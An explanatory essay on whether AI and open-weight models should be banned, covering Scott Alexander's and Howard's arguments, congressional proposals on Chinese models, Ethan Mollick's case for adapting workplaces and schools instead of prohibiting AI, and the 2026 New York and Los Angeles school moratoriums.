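In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues against fighting for a ban now, because the fight would use up political capital and fail. He thinks open weights probably can't last anyway, and expects the government to ban them soon after the first serious harm. He argues that this should be soon enough because the danger will grow gradually, with AI making terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He admits that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning,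 because biological attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast. A late ban would also do nothing about the model the attackers had already downloaded. Alexander's plan works only if the first models to cause serious harm are much less dangerous than the ones a ban would stop.

The best argument for openness is that restricting access to weights concentrates power. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that people who have a model's weights can do far more with it than people who use it through a restricted service. If AI becomes extremely powerful, rules that keep the weights inside a few companies will make those companies extremely powerful too. Others will then try to steal the weights or take control of the companies, and the public will have no comparable AI to defend itself with. Lambert made a narrower version of this argument about Mythos, saying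 it was untenable for the security of essential infrastructure around the world to depend on one private company's decisions.

Open weights do less to counter concentrated power than Howard hoped, because people who can use and alter a model still depend on a few rich companies for the next one. But they can keep the model they have, which is much better than depending entirely on a closed service.

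Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, not how they develop it. He argued that a model does nothing until somebody connects it to something, and that most laws already punish people for causing harm instead of restricting general-purpose tools. He suggested requiring companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks for the riskiest cases. Governments can enforce such rules against hospitals or power companies, and can change the rules if they work badly. The rules are much less effective against criminals, who will not disclose anything.

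In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees proposed similar limits, though based on a model's country of origin. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that they made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also wanted an American open-weight initiative and an AI "bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. Such a list would help with the problem of renamed models if suppliers fill it in honestly.

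The chairmen compared Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. The comparison supports acting before companies come to depend on Chinese models. It is less relevant to hacking, since an attacker abroad can use GLM-5.3 without an American contract or customer. Against hacking, the chairmen recommended sharing threat information and strengthening defences.

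## Mollick's case for adapting instead of prohibiting

Mollick advised organisations against trying to ban AI nearly five months before he argued that no policy could do so. In *On holding back the strange AI tide* (One Useful Thing, 23 July 2023), he described leaders of companies and schools who were desperate to make sure that AI changed nothing. He thought they would fail and would lose much of the benefit of AI in the attempt. He discussed closed products such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 and did not mention open models.

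### Ignoring, banning and centralising

Mollick argued that if a company ignores AI, its employees start using it anyway. They keep quiet about it because they fear that they will be punished or that others will value their work less. He called these employees "secret cyborgs".

He thought a ban had much the same result. Companies usually imposed one on legal advice that was well meant but sometimes technically wrong. Employees kept using AI on their phones and home computers, and still told nobody. A ban could even worsen the problem that worried the lawyers. A company is less protected when an employee secretly pastes a client's contract into a personal account than when the employee uses an approved service. Mollick noted that AI companies already sold services that met strict privacy standards.

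Many large companies preferred to centralise AI by building internal chatbots, usually on OpenAI's models, and deciding at head office what they were for. Companies had controlled email and video conferencing in the same way, because that software was expensive to install. But GPT-4 was free through Microsoft's Bing in 169 countries, so employees already had AI on their phones that was as good as anything their company could offer. Executives were also unlikely to know how AI could help with a particular employee's tasks, and Mollick doubted that employees would try anything interesting with an official chatbot they knew the company was monitoring.

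He gave no figures for secret use at work, and seems to have relied on his conversations with organisations. But workers who could get much better results by using AI on their phones had a good reason to ignore a ban. In January 2024 he described in One Useful Thing a trial that he and colleagues had run at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it.

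Still, a ban that some employees evade can stop others, and it can keep AI out of a company's products and records. Mollick's better point is that the company fails to learn from employees who hide their AI use. If one employee finds a way to do a weekly report in ten minutes and hides it, nobody else can copy the method.

### Rewards, experiments and new ways of teaching

Mollick proposed instead that companies give workers reasons to share what they had found. Workers would need to know that the company would reward them rather than punish them, and that neither they nor their colleagues would lose their jobs because of the methods they shared. He suggested giving staff broad access to AI, with rules to protect proprietary information, as well as libraries of useful prompts and time to experiment. He advised companies not to wait for consultants or their own research departments to tell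 them how to use AI, because nobody yet knew the best uses.

Mollick's example of what one person could do was Jussi Kemppainen, who was making an entire adventure game alone, using AI to help with the characters, code, dialogue and graphics. But Kemppainen had no employer to hide anything from, so his case doesn't show how to get employees to share.

IgniteTech, a software company that Mollick described in January 2024, tried a much harsher approach. Its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, bought every employee a ChatGPT subscription and paid cash prizes for good prompts. He also fired everyone who had not at least tried AI by the end of the month. Another organisation made teams spend a couple of hours trying to automate a job before they could advertise it. Employees there had a reason to keep their best prompts to themselves, since a good prompt might lead the company not to hire the colleague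 they needed.

Leaving people to experiment may also help some much more than others. Mollick described a six-month study in Kenya in which small business owners got advice from GPT-4. The best performers improved by 20%, but the weakest did worse, partly because they asked questions the AI answered badly and partly because they could not act on its advice. Some workers would probably need training as well as access.

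In education, Mollick thought AI could already do at least part of almost every assignment. He gave Claude 2 the full text of his previous book and asked for a book report, an essay on the book's strengths and weaknesses, and an application of its ideas to a chewing gum delivery startup. He found few errors. Many teachers wanted to return to handwritten essays and oral exams. He accepted these as stopgaps while schools worked out what to do next, but hoped schools would eventually redesign teaching around AI, including tutoring for every student.

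Mollick had no objection, at least for a while, to handwritten exams, which ban AI for a couple of hours in a room where a teacher can watch. His case against bans is strongest where nobody can see what people are doing.

### What open models add

OpenAI and Microsoft could have cut off the secret cyborgs of July 2023 at any time by withdrawing GPT-4, but an employer could not make the companies do it. Workplace bans could therefore fail even without open models, as long as employees could reach a chatbot outside work.

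Open models matter only if the closed products disappear, for example because a government orders their developers to shut them down. In December 2023, a shutdown would have left people with models roughly as good as the original ChatGPT. Mollick's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) counts 180 models that are better than GPT-4 was at its release. Many of them have open weights, and nineteen of the 180 can run on a modern smartphone. An employee who lost every closed product would now still have a better model than the one Mollick was describing in 2023.

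However, the most valuable uses of AI at work have become harder to hide. In March, Mollick wrote in *The Shape of the Thing* (2026) that people had moved from chatting with AI to managing agents, which can do hours of work on their own. His example was a three-person team at the security company StrongDM, whose agents write and test software without humans writing or reviewing the code. The team expects each engineer to spend at least $1,000 a day on AI. Few employees would pay that themselves, and an agent working on a company's software also needs access to its systems, which the company can refuse. A workplace ban might therefore prevent more of the useful work now than in 2023, although it would still do little to stop employees from getting help with an email.

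The case against centralising has weakened too. Mollick said in 2023 that companies had no better AI than the public. Anthropic later gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders but not to the public, so some organisations had a model their employees could not get at home.

### A family password and fast regulations

In January 2024, after showing how easily he could fake his own voice and video, Mollick also advised readers to agree on a secret family password. A parent can ask for the password if a caller sounds like their daughter and asks for money. A scammer can copy her voice from a recording, but the recording is unlikely to contain a word the family has never used in public.

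The password costs nothing and works whether the scammer used a closed service or a model at home. But it protects only the families that have one, and they have to remember it, and remember to ask for it, during what seems to be an emergency. A daughter who really is in trouble might forget it.

At a Wharton webinar in 2024, Mollick recommended that governments use what he called "fast regulations". Regulators would watch closely and act against harms as they emerged. He worried that too many rules made in advance would stifle experiments and good uses, and he thought some bad uses were "baked in" anyway. He acknowledged that regulators were not yet ready to work like this, Knowledge at Wharton reported.

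Waiting for harm before acting makes sense when people can notice the harm early and put it right. If a bank's AI unfairly rejects loan applications, a regulator can order the bank to stop using it and reconsider the applicants. The approach is much worse for sudden or deadly harms, since no regulator can undo the deaths from a biological attack. Scott Alexander's plan to ban open weights after the first serious harm has the same problem.

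Governments are also slow to act, even on harms that are easy to see. Mollick made his first deepfake in February 2023, but federal law did not require American platforms to remove intimate deepfakes until May 2026.

Reacting too fast also has risks. In *The Shape of the Thing*, Mollick described a week in late February 2026 when a small research firm published a fictional scenario about AI destroying established businesses, and share prices moved sharply. Four days later the financial company Block announced 40% layoffs and implied that AI was the reason, which Mollick thought was probably a cover. A government that had rushed out a rule that week might have been responding to a fictional scenario and a false explanation for layoffs.

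Waiting is riskier with open models because nobody can recall one after release. Mollick's own argument is therefore a good reason to test the most dangerous models before release. He was wary of rules made in advance, but testing a few frontier models would barely affect the ordinary experiments he wanted to protect.

Mollick sometimes asked people to prepare for a harm he expected instead of waiting, as with the family password and his June 2026 countdown for securing IT systems. Preparing is much safer than relying on regulators to respond to the harm.

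### Disruption and choice

In *Catastrophe / Eucatastrophe*, a 2023 post in One Useful Thing, Mollick wrote that "disruption is fairly inevitable" but that its effects on companies and schools are not. He expected the disruption even if AI development stopped, for three reasons that don't depend on open models: early studies showed large productivity gains, the most exposed jobs were well paid, and Microsoft and Google were about to add AI to their office software.

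Mollick hoped AI would bring many small "eucatastrophes", J. R. R. Tolkien's word for sudden happy turns in a story, by taking over tedious work or helping students who had fallen behind. He feared that unimaginative managers would use it for surveillance and layoffs instead. He argued that companies had a commercial reason to keep their staff, because a firm that used its extra capacity to do more should beat one that did the same work with fewer people.

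That argument works best for a company that can sell more of what it makes. A firm with a fixed number of customers may have little use for the extra capacity. Its managers still have choices, but if rivals cut staff and prices, some of those choices can become very expensive, and the firm may have to follow.

Axios raised a similar objection in an interview on 2 November 2026, asking him whether chief executives under pressure for profits could make such choices. He replied that most of those he talked to did not want pure automation, because firing everyone and replacing them with AI would not build a competitive advantage. This is weak evidence, since executives have an incentive to tell a management professor that they value their staff.

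In the same interview, which Mills (2026) published as *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mollick agreed that people should worry about an AI apocalypse, but he was concerned that this worry left too little attention for harms already on their way. He wanted policy to encourage companies to use AI to augment workers instead of automating their jobs. He did not specify what such a policy would contain, or discuss bans or open models. But he was asking for a policy on jobs before the full effects arrived, which goes further than the fast regulations of 2024.

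He also thinks time is short. *The Shape of the Thing* warns that there are no clear rules or role models yet for using AI at work, in schools or in government. Organisations that find good uses now are setting precedents for everyone else, and the chance to shape AI may not last long. An excerpt from *Co-Existence*, which Knowledge at Wharton published as *The Next Phase of AI* (2026), opens just before ChatGPT's release, with some of the world's best forecasters trying to predict when an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad. According to the book's website, AIs have since done so.

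In *The Overhang* (2026), a September post, Mollick attributed the growing worries about AI to how slowly human institutions keep up with it. He also thought that people were barely using what existing models could do. If institutions are too slow, however, one could conclude that AI development should slow down. Mollick prefers to help people catch up, which would be useful whether or not development slows.

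In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree with Mollick that AI is transformative and that people and organisations will adapt to it more slowly than it improves. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform. Mollick's most concrete advice is for managers, teachers and families, who can act on their own but cannot do everything. A family password protects one household from a cloned voice, while a bank that delays unusual transfers could protect all its customers, including those who have never heard of voice cloning.

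### Two school districts try a ban

According to the website for *Co-Existence*, the question used to be whether to use AI and is now how to live alongside it. The two largest school districts in the United States are still deciding whether students should use AI. On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a moratorium on students' use of generative AI through eighth grade, when pupils are about 13. Klein (2026) reported in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that it affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students that week.

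Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York had blocked it on school devices and networks the next month, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy. Mollick published his post about the tide between these two changes, so he had some reason to think bans would not last.

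The new bans may be harder to apply because companies have since built AI into much more software. Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reported that switching off generative AI across a district is very difficult and maybe impossible. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that New York had not made clear which tools its ban covered days before classes began.

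A school can still decide what happens in its lessons, even if it cannot control what students do at home. Secret AI use also does different damage in schools than in companies. A company still gets a usable report when an employee secretly has AI write it, but nobody needs a student's essay, and a student who has AI write it misses the practice. Mollick accepts this. In a 2025 WBUR interview, *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?*, he said that students who hand all their thinking to AI gain nothing from it. He also said that using AI as a tutor seemed to have a very big impact in classrooms from Harvard to Nigeria.

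The wider evidence is less encouraging. In November 2026, Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* reported on a Stanford review that found only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. As Mollick would expect, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

*A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) reports that parents who oppose AI in classrooms say schools are experimenting on children with an unproven technology. They have a point, since there are so few good studies. Mollick wrote in January 2024 that educators needed to experiment actively to find good uses, and someone does have to run the missing studies. But a few schools could do that with willing families while the others wait. A district that keeps AI out of lessons for a year can let it back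 in, as both of these districts have shown.
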